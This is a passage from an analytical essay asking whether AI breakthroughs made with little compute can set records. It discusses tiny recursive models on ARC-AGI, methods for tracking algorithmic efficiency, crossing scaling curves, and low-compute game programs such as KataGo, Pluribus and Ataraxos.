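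In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It has only 27 million parameters and was not pretrained on text. It drafts an answer, then either stops or refines the draft in another round. Within each round, a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module take turns. Its developers reported a score of 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's.

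ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The planner and worker mattered little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points. Repeated refinement mattered much more, as one extra round raised the score by 13 points and going from one round to eight doubled it.

The training data mattered too. The developers had trained the model on 960 puzzles, including the solved examples (though not the answers) from the 400 evaluation puzzles. When ARC Prize trained it on only the examples from those 400, it still scored 31 per cent. The model had mostly learned the rule of each test puzzle from that puzzle's own examples during training. It identifies each puzzle by a label, and can't attempt a puzzle if it hasn't trained on that label.

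*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller and better model that replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters. It scored 44.6 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 37.0 and 4.9 per cent. Training took about three days on four H100s, which would cost less than $600. If the GPUs ran at 30 per cent of peak speed, that is about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, a three-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

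The tiny network still scored below xAI's Grok 4, which Jolicoeur-Martineau lists at 66.7 and 16.0 per cent on the same two tests. The network was also trained only for these puzzles, while the models it was compared with can do many other things.

Later tests made the result look narrower still. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a version that scored 40 per cent by taking a majority vote over its answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. It scored 29.25 per cent when given one unaltered copy, and zero when given the wrong puzzle labels. It reached nearly all of its accuracy at the first recursive step, so further recursion added little after training.

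At first, these networks didn't seem to benefit from scaling, which would mean that a rich developer couldn't improve them simply by making them bigger. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, Jolicoeur-Martineau found that doubling the number of layers reduced accuracy from 87.4 to 79.5 per cent, because the larger network overfitted its 1,000 training puzzles.

However, the obstacle may just have been a shortage of data. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, tested a related network that reached at most about 74 per cent when trained on 1,000 Sudokus, whereas its developers had reported 96.6 per cent with 5,000. Glass and colleagues' own network, a simplified Tiny Recursive Model, scored 50.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A larger related network they cite, with twice as many layers and twice as many passes through the training data, scored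 53.8 and 16.0 per cent, so extra compute seems to help here too.

Large general models now hold the ARC-AGI records by a wide margin. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The best small-budget entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition scored 24 per cent, but ARC Prize put its cost at $0.20 a puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6 per cent.

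ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, suits the tiny networks even less because it has no solved examples to train on. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all of the games, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026.

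ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the benchmark's standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one that preserves its reasoning from one step to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra raised those scores to 70.3 and 100 per cent. These results may not be due to compute alone. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

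These results also bear on the argument from the brain. In 2025 Sutskever said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A year later, on the setup that preserves its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3's levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. The games are simple and predictable compared with most of life, and the model had an enormous amount of training. But a large model can evidently become quick at learning new things, so a small developer can't count on being the only one with a system that learns efficiently. People are still far cheaper to run. The 99.9 per cent result cost about $19,000, whereas the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

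### What would vindicate this view

The clearest evidence would be a system that took the lead across a broad range of tasks with, say, a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training run. Its total would have to include the compute used to train any model it started from and any stronger model it learned from, which matters for low-compute rivals such as DeepSeek. A hundredfold advantage would equal about four and a half years of algorithmic progress at the 2.8-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume. It would also be more than twice the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found between efficient and inefficient models.

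The next test would come when a richer developer adopted the method. If a hundred times as much compute then produced a much better system, the small developer would lead only until others copied the method. If the extra compute added almost nothing, the strongest form of this view would be right, and compute would no longer decide who has the best AI.

The closest examples so far of a breakthrough with little compute reaching the top are poker and Stratego programs that needed only modest hardware, but each plays a single game. Among general systems, the closest are the 2026 Claude models mentioned earlier, which advanced the frontier with roughly a tenth of the largest known training compute. However, Anthropic is one of the developers with the most compute.

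## The case that methods are found cheaply and pay off when scaled

On the third view, researchers find most new methods in small experiments, and developers with far more compute then use those methods to set records. An advance made with little compute can therefore matter a great deal even if the people who made it never build a top system. A good result on a small compute budget is mainly a sign that the method may be worth scaling. Tracking the best performance at every budget would help forecasters predict the record, because the small-budget end of the efficiency frontier should tend to improve first.

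### Fixing the score and measuring the compute

Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, set out an early version of this view in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Researchers usually reported progress as a higher score, so readers couldn't tell whether a gain came from a better method or a bigger computer. Hernandez and Brown instead fixed the score and measured how much compute each new network needed to reach it.

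Hernandez and Brown's main target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of the images. For more than a dozen later networks, they counted how many passes through the training images each needed to reach that level. They then multiplied the passes by the number of images and the operations per image to get the compute.

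AlexNet took 90 passes and about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took four passes with about half as many operations per image, which together account for the 44-fold drop mentioned earlier. The compute needed halved every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law (the long-running improvement in computer chips) would have cut the cost only 11-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu later extended the analysis to 2022 and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

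The figure of 44 depends on details of how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the drop would have been 30-fold. A smoother learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the adjustments are at each stage of training, often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. The figure also leaves out whatever progress made AlexNet possible, because efficiency gains can be measured only after a result has first been achieved. Hernandez and Brown thought this earlier progress was probably larger than the progress they measured.

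Hernandez and Brown called the most efficient models "promising candidates for scaling up and potentially achieving overall top performance". They wanted researchers to report training efficiency routinely, since every training run already produces the necessary data. The transformer's inventors, for example, could tell them that it had matched an older translation system a fifth of the way through training, which put the compute saving at 61-fold.

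OpenAI argued in its announcement of the work that if the best overall performance continues to depend on large-scale compute, it is worth measuring the progress that people, often academics, make with less. The company started a public list of efficiency records, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), for two image-recognition and two translation targets, and invited submissions. As of January 2025, nobody had changed the list since June 1, 2020, seven weeks after OpenAI created it. Epoch AI now tracks efficiency gains on its page *AI software progress*.

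A single fixed accuracy target can also hide methods worth scaling. In Hernandez and Brown's data, a 2014 network called VGG-11 needed 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so it would have counted as a loss of efficiency on their list. But with further training it reached about 87 per cent accuracy, compared with AlexNet's 79.

### How much compute discovery has taken

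This view also needs evidence that new methods come from small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute was used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each method. For about half the methods, those experiments used no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. All the experiments in the transformer paper together used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a twenty-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute.

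Barnett's list is better evidence than a few famous examples because it starts from the methods that models actually used. But it includes only successes, leaving out failed experiments and often the later, larger tests that showed a method still worked at scale. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no training compute because they only do the same mathematics more efficiently, but testing them can still take a lot of hardware. One of them, ZeRO, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. The list also excludes methods that closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret.

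The compute needed to discover new methods has also been growing, at about 2.5-fold a year among methods that needed a substantial amount. Compute for frontier training runs has grown faster, at fivefold a year, so the experiments have probably been shrinking relative to the models that benefit from them.

Barnett's list also can't show what share of promising small results go on to work at scale. Some do, such as Muon, a training algorithm that came out of a contest to train a small language model quickly and has since helped train much larger ones. But if most others fail, a record set with little compute is, by itself, weak evidence that a method will work at scale.

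### Building a frontier tracker

A tracker needs a fixed task and a fixed metric. For language models, bits per byte is a good metric. It is the total loss on a held-out text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes. Loss per token would be misleading because models divide text into tokens differently. The organisers also have to decide whether entrants may choose their own training data, since better data can look like a better training method.

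Each entry should record the score at several points during training, the training compute, the inference compute, and the compute used for any stronger model it learned from. Failed entries are also worth keeping, because without them nobody can work out how often promising methods fail.

A fair comparison requires tuning the old method as much as the new one, because otherwise it can show a gain that isn't real. When Gundlach and colleagues compared network designs, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes for every design. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found that, with the right settings, a simple training algorithm called SGD performs only very slightly worse on transformers than the popular Adam, though researchers had long thought it inherently worse. With rigorous tuning, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds usable scaling laws even for models with a few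 million parameters, but it advises care in extrapolating them.

The comparison should cover several budgets, preferably at least a factor of ten apart. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), which covers models used in particle physics, draws the frontier as the lower edge of all the runs. This requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but forecasting performance at larger budgets requires a formula. A good test of the formula is to fit it without the largest runs and check whether it predicts them.

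The Marin Speedrun, described in the project brief *Project1*, is already a tracker of roughly this kind for small language models. Entrants choose their own compute budget, and the organisers plot the results as a frontier. The organisers measure compute as the number of operations the chips could have performed in the time taken, so entrants also benefit from keeping their chips busy.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimated a frontier from thousands of already released models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98 per cent of the scores at any given amount of pretraining compute. They took the frontier to have moved if clearly more than 2 per cent of the models from the next three months beat that curve. On four of the benchmarks it barely moved between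 mid-2024 and early 2025, while on hard mathematics problems it kept rising. This test could miss gradual progress, because even if efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of only 1.3 over three months.

### What the shape of a gain suggests

If a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every budget, its performance curve is the old one shifted sideways on a logarithmic compute axis. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one small test can measure such a gain only if we already know the gain is constant. Once everyone has adopted the method, the record should improve without changing who holds it.

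A steeper slope makes a method a much stronger candidate, because its gain grows with compute. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, with MaMMUT, which also learns to write the captions. CLIP was better in small runs, but MaMMUT overtook it between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP on all three datasets, for both classifying and retrieving images.

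Their curves predicted the ranking at larger scale correctly but overestimated the margin. They predicted that a large MaMMUT model would classify 82.0 per cent of images correctly, with a 95 per cent interval of 81.5 to 82.6. The model they trained scored 80.3 per cent. It still beat a comparable CLIP model, which scored 79.2 per cent, but used about a fifth more compute. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the large model was trained on each image about nine times, whereas the prediction assumed little repetition.

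If a method's scaling curve has a flatter slope, its advantage will shrink as compute grows and may reverse. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the standard practice of removing low-quality pages from web text before training. They compared a sample of unfiltered text with five filtered versions. The unfiltered text gave the worst results of the six at low compute and the best at high compute.

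This reversal required both larger models and longer training. At 15 million parameters, unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to beat most of the filtered versions, so a tracker limited to very small models would have missed the reversal. A reversal can also require too much compute to matter soon. Mohri and colleagues project that, for a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could beat a standard filtered version from about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

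If a gain appears at only one compute budget, the most likely explanation is tuning. The post *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, from Gundlach and colleagues' research group, describes "scale-specific effects", such as learning rate adjustments that help only at a particular model size. Such a method is a poor candidate for scaling, however large its gain, until someone reproduces the gain at other budgets.

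### A worked example of crossing curves

Another invented example shows how tests at several small compute budgets can reveal that a newer method will overtake an older one at a much larger budget. Let x be compute divided by 10^18 FLOP. Method A's loss exceeds the irreducible loss by x^(−0.05), and the newer method B's exceeds it by 1.1 × x^(−0.06). At 10^18 FLOP, x is 1, so the excess is 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B, and A does better.

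To find B's compute-equivalent gain, we give B compute x and ask how much compute y method A would need to match it:

y^(−0.05) = 1.1 × x^(−0.06)

Raising both sides to the power −20 gives

y = 1.1^(−20) × x^1.2

and dividing by x gives the gain:

y/x = 1.1^(−20) × x^0.2 ≈ 0.149 × x^0.2

| Compute (FLOP) | A's score | B's score | B's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 0.15 |
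| 10^19 | 0.891 | 0.958 | 0.24 |
| 10^20 | 0.794 | 0.834 | 0.37 |
| 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 1.0 |
| 10^25 | 0.447 | 0.418 | 3.7 |

The curves cross where the gain is 1. That happens when x^0.2 = 1.1^20, so x = 1.1^100, or about 13,800, which is 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. (These gains are for a given budget of B. If we fix A's budget instead, as Gundlach and colleagues do, the gain at 10^25 FLOP is 3.0, but the crossing point is the same.)

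Someone who tested both methods only at 10^18 FLOP would drop B. If they also tested at 10^19 and 10^20, B would still lose every time, but its gain would rise by a factor of about 1.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. If that continued, B would catch up a little above 10^22 FLOP. The six test runs together would use less than 2 per cent of the compute of one run at that scale.

In practice, the difficulty is measuring the slopes precisely enough. If d is the difference between the two exponents, the curves cross at x = 1.1^(1/d). In the example d is 0.010, and small errors in it move the crossing a long way:

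| Difference in exponents | Curves cross at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0.015 | 5.7 × 10^20 |
| 0.012 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| 0.010 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 0.008 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| 0.005 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 0 | Never |

A 1 per cent error in one score is enough to cause errors of this size. Suppose we calculate B's slope from its scores at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. If the second score is 1 per cent too high, we would expect the crossing at about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If it is 1 per cent too low, we would expect the crossing at 2.5 × 10^21. Spreading the tests over four powers of ten instead of two would halve the error in the slope.

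Real extrapolations are similarly sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, an older design, and used them to estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets. When they raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by a quarter, while keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

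The slope may also change with scale. According to *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), loss curves at realistic budgets depart from a pure power law, partly because models learn different kinds of training text at different rates. Developers also tend to shift the mixture of training text towards code and reasoning partway through large runs, which a small trial with a fixed mixture doesn't reproduce.

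### Missing data, metrics and gaming

A public tracker can include only what people disclose, and the compute estimates that exist can mislead. Zhang and colleagues compared scores after all training with the compute used for pretraining alone, so a model improved by a lot of reinforcement learning would seem to have used its pretraining compute more efficiently.

Secrecy is harder to correct for, because the developers with the best methods have the most reason to hide them. If the public frontier stops moving, progress may have slowed, or the leading developers may have stopped publishing. An outsider might notice a secret method only when a new model scores higher than expected for its compute, and distillation or better data could explain that just as well.

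The choice of metric can also determine which method looks best. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* discusses how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. He trained on fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web text, while the original used perhaps 100 billion tokens. The newer text may be better training data in general, or it may just be more similar to the test.

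One current candidate for scaling is a training method from the AI company Magic. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the method matches four leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 15 to 127 times less compute. Magic fitted a curve to runs of about 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, so the evidence spans a roughly thousandfold range of compute. But the company doesn't compare its method with those of the closed developers, who may have found similar gains. It is also hard to say how the method would do at 10^26 FLOP, because the first two tenfold increases in compute each lowered the loss by about 0.12 bits per byte, while the third lowered it by 0.06.

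Competition gives people a reason to improve their score without improving the method. OpenAI has run a contest to train a very small language model in ten minutes on eight H100s. To claim a record for a new training method, an entrant had to lower the loss by at least 0.005 and submit enough repeat runs to show that the gain was unlikely to be luck. Under the contest's guide to record submissions, entries that change the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, get extra scrutiny because a bug there can improve the score unfairly. Organisers could also rerun each winning method at a compute budget the entrant hadn't chosen, which would expose many tricks that work at only one scale.

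None of these precautions would help with a method that shows no promise in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods reduce performance at small scale but improve it at large scale. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to discover as experiments grow, because their advantage becomes so large that even a badly implemented version beats a well-tuned older method. If the most important methods depend on scale in this way, developers with large experiment budgets will tend to find them first, and the record could improve before the small-budget end of the frontier does.

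## What game-playing systems show

Games offer the cleanest evidence on these three views, because the rules stay fixed and two programs can settle which is stronger by playing each other. Researchers usually express strength as an Elo rating. The difference d between two players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated one wins:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of games, and a lead of 400 points about 91 per cent.

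### Go

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaGo first on human games and then on games against itself. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, using 48 TPUs (Google's AI chips) to choose its moves. An improved version, AlphaGo Master, needed only four TPUs to play. It beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017 (*Learning to Play*, 2026). The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. After three days of self-play it beat the 2016 version 100–0, according to Google DeepMind (2017), and it kept improving for over a month.

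Playing took less compute than before, but training did not. Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first AI models to use more than 10^23 FLOP in training, over ten times as much as any earlier model. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's training games, and that AlphaZero surpassed the 2016 AlphaGo after eight hours of training. Up to this point, the best Go program was also one of the AI systems that took the most compute to train.

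David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, then found that a Go program could become nearly as strong with much less compute. His *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, which also learned only from self-play. Wu compared it mainly with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, which trained on 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo passed ELF after 19 days on about 27 of the same GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, a 50-fold reduction. With equal search, it won 239 of 400 games against ELF. AlphaZero's own training for Go took about 41 TPU-years, but on different chips, so the 50-fold figure applies only to ELF.

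To see where the saving came from, Wu removed one technique at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Technique removed | Training time compared with the full version |
|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only some turns and quickly on the rest | 1.37 times |
| Exploring unlikely moves, then dropping the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 times |
| Letting the network use information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
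| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |

Predicting who will own each point helps because the network can't work out from a win or loss alone which part of the board it misjudged. KataGo also varied its search depth, because a network needs many finished games to learn who is winning but deep search to learn good moves. It searched deeply on about a quarter of turns and only briefly on the others, so it got more games for the same compute.

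The six factors multiply to about 9. The first four techniques, which could work in other games, account for a factor of 3.6, and the two that use knowledge of Go account for a factor of 2.6. Differences in engineering probably explain some of the rest of the 50-fold saving. Wu also thinks 9 is too low, because the test runs lasted only two days and several techniques were still becoming more useful when the runs ended. Three of the techniques made little difference early on, so a shorter test could have missed their benefit.

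Once the method worked, more compute improved it further. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training behind KataGo's latest networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times the original 513, and describes KataGo as the strongest Go program available to the public. This broadly fits the third view, since a method that first stood out for its efficiency later led its field with more compute. The paper also shows a limit of ratings, because a program can be far stronger than any human and still lose to an opponent trained specifically to exploit it.

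### Dota 2

OpenAI relied mainly on scale in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI ran an existing reinforcement learning algorithm on up to 1,536 GPUs, with many more machines playing the games. The system, OpenAI Five, trained for 180 days over ten months and used 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, although all these games allowed only 17 of Dota's 117 characters.

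During those ten months, OpenAI changed the network, the training setup or the version of the game more than 20 times. Each time, it transferred what the old network had learned into the new one. The team then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth as much as OpenAI Five, and won over 98 per cent of the games between them.

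OpenAI could not have saved four-fifths of its compute by starting with Rerun because, as Berner and colleagues point out, the final setup came from lessons they learned during the first run. Rerun took 150 petaflop/s-days to match and slightly exceed a known result, but the compute needed for discovery includes the 770 used in the original run.

### Poker

Search is much harder in poker than in Go because players can't see each other's cards. Opponents will notice if a program bets only when its hand is good, so it can't judge a bet by looking only at the hand it holds. In 2017, the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em after using about 15 million processor-core hours on a supercomputer, according to Fortune (2019).

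Two years after Libratus, its creators, Brown and Sandholm, built Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker with far less compute. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that Pluribus trained for eight days on one 64-core server. That came to 12,400 core-hours and would have cost about $144 to rent. At the same price per core-hour, Libratus would have cost about $174,000.

Pluribus learned its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much better it would have done with each alternative action, then chose the better actions more often. A newer version of this procedure gave less weight to early rounds, when the program was still playing almost at random.

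The larger change was in search. Libratus searched only when it could follow the hand to its end, which would take too much computation with six players. Pluribus looked a limited distance ahead and assumed that each player could then choose among four strategies: Pluribus's basic strategy, or one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. This assumption discouraged predictable play. During matches Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors, while Libratus had used 100.

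In 10,000 hands with five professionals at the table, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. The standard error was 2.5, even after a correction for luck, so the size of its advantage is uncertain from this match alone. It also beat two professionals who each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it.

### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the game through self-play and used no search. It reached an all-time top-three ranking on the website Gravon, according to Google DeepMind (2022). In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the former world champion Vincent de Boer said he would expect DeepNash to do very well at the World Championship.

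In a demonstration at the 2023 championship, however, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues add in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most strong players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there. They estimate, partly from a DeepNash developer's recollection of how long training took, that the training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

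The Stratego program Ataraxos trained for a week on 16 H100 GPUs, and a second network, which guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, trained for four days on four H100s. The training cost less than $8,000 in total. In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew four and lost one, although only Niemeijer could adapt to his opponent's play.

The main difficulty in training was that self-play can cycle through strategies when information is hidden, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats only the last one. Sokota and colleagues made large changes to the strategy early in training, while a strong penalty kept it unpredictable. They then reduced the penalty and the size of the changes. They also trained only on the moves that made the most difference, which made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast.

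The main training run cost about a 500th as much as DeepNash's and used about a 30th as many games. Much of the saving therefore came from learning more from each game, but each game must also have cost about a 17th as much to play and learn from. The $8,000 excludes the experiments that led to the final training.

The approach also grew out of work on much smaller games. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a study, co-authored by Sokota, that used standard test games to challenge researchers' long-held assumption that algorithms designed around game theory would beat general-purpose ones when information is hidden. Ataraxos then showed that a general-purpose algorithm could also work in a game as large as Stratego.

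*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) extends this to a faster game, in which two players build up armies on a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The researchers trained a network of 15 million parameters for seven days on four GPUs, which would cost about $1,300 at $2 per GPU-hour. Their program came first in all ten weekly rankings while it was playing on the public site, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It uses no search and can play on a laptop.

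An earlier Generals.io program had learned from expert games and received extra rewards for making progress. Straka and colleagues rewarded their own program only for winning. In a separate test, they found that the extra rewards gave a lead of 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training but only 90 after 48. This small example of an advantage that shrinks with compute fits Sutton's argument that built-in knowledge helps most at first.

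### Small boards as a guide to large ones

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) tested whether experiments on a small version of a game can predict how much compute a larger version needs. Jones used Hex, in which players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. He chose it because the board can be any size and because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones could therefore set perfect play at zero Elo and give weaker play a negative rating.

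Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had every pair from the same board size play 1,024 games. The training took about 500 hours on a gaming GPU.

For each board size, the highest rating at each amount of compute forms an efficiency frontier. All seven frontiers had the same shape: flat while the networks played at random, then a straight rise as compute was multiplied, then flat again at perfect play. On the rising part, the fitted formula is

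Elo = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4400

where C is training compute in FLOP and n is the width of the board. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 500 points, until play is perfect. Twice the compute adds about 150, enough to win roughly 70 per cent of games. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and notes a curious parallel. If two players draw random numbers, one of them drawing twice as many, that player has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest.

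Setting the rating to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play, which is about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP on a 3×3 board and 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP on a 9×9 board. It rises sevenfold each time the board gets one cell wider.

Jones then fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict the frontiers on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error shrank roughly exponentially as he added board sizes to the fit. A researcher with only enough compute for the small boards could therefore have estimated how much compute the large ones would need.

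This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn about large systems from small ones. But every network in the study used the same method, so the results don't show whether small boards can predict which of two methods will work better on a large board. Repeating the experiment with a rival method could test this. Jones also cautioned that the smooth curves might be peculiar to Hex, though *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

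### Trading training for search

Jones also measured how far search during play can replace training. On the 9×9 board, he let the networks examine from one to 512 positions before each move. With ten times the training compute, a program could search about a fifteenth as much and play equally well. A program that examined 64 positions per move, for example, would then need only about four. This stops once a program examines only one position per move, because it can't search any less.

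Whether the trade saves compute depends on how much the program will play. If training takes T compute and all the program's games together take P, then ten times the training adds 9T and saves 14/15 of P. This reduces total compute only if P is more than about 9.6 times T. More search therefore uses much less compute for a few exhibition matches, while more training may use less for a program that millions of people use.

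Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily. He suggested that this is because search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

The rating gained from extra computation varies between games and methods. With search, the Stratego program Ataraxos used about 300 times as much computation per move, and its rating rose from 2,095 to 2,218. That is about 50 Elo points for each tenfold increase, whereas Jones's figures imply more than 400 in Hex. Luck narrows rating differences in Stratego, and Ataraxos's search imitates a single step of training, which limits how much it can improve play. In a shorter version of Stratego, Sokota and colleagues' program beat three of the four top-ranked players without any search.

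### Cheap repeats and cheap records

KataGo and Rerun both began by repeating what a system trained with more compute had already done. Their developers knew that self-play could produce a superhuman player, and Rerun's also knew which settings to use. The two systems show that the compute needed to match a result can fall quickly, much as Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, but they don't show that a low-compute method can set a record.

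Pluribus, Ataraxos and the Generals.io program were the first to beat the best humans at their respective games. Ataraxos is the strongest example of a breakthrough made with little compute. DeepMind had spent hundreds of times as much on the same game without beating the best humans, so its larger budget didn't make up for a worse method.

However, none of these programs had to overtake a richer developer that was still trying to win. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match against DeepNash, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Epoch AI found no game-playing models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP after 2021, as the largest projects shifted to language. Systems trained with little compute may hold these records partly because the developers with the most compute stopped competing for them.

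More compute would probably have helped the cheap systems too. Brown and Sandholm say more memory and computation would have allowed a more detailed basic strategy and better play. They kept the strategy small so that Pluribus could run on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. When Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos without spreading the work over many GPUs, it improved in a similar way but ended up much weaker. A developer with DeepNash's budget and Ataraxos's methods could therefore probably build a stronger program than either.

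### Why cheap records were possible, and whether language is similar

Game-playing systems owe much of their success to exact, fast simulators. Because a game's rules are complete, a program can generate any number of games and determine the winner of each with certainty. Straka and colleagues rewrote Generals.io to run entirely on a GPU, where it could simulate about 43 million turns per second with random moves. Each of OpenAI's game-playing machines produced only 7.5 steps of Dota 2 per second. Dota's rules take hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so a similar rewrite would have been far harder.

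Better search mattered in some games. It was central to Pluribus and to Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* that Obscuro beat the previous best program and the world's best human players. But the Generals.io program used no search, so search isn't always necessary to set a record with little compute.

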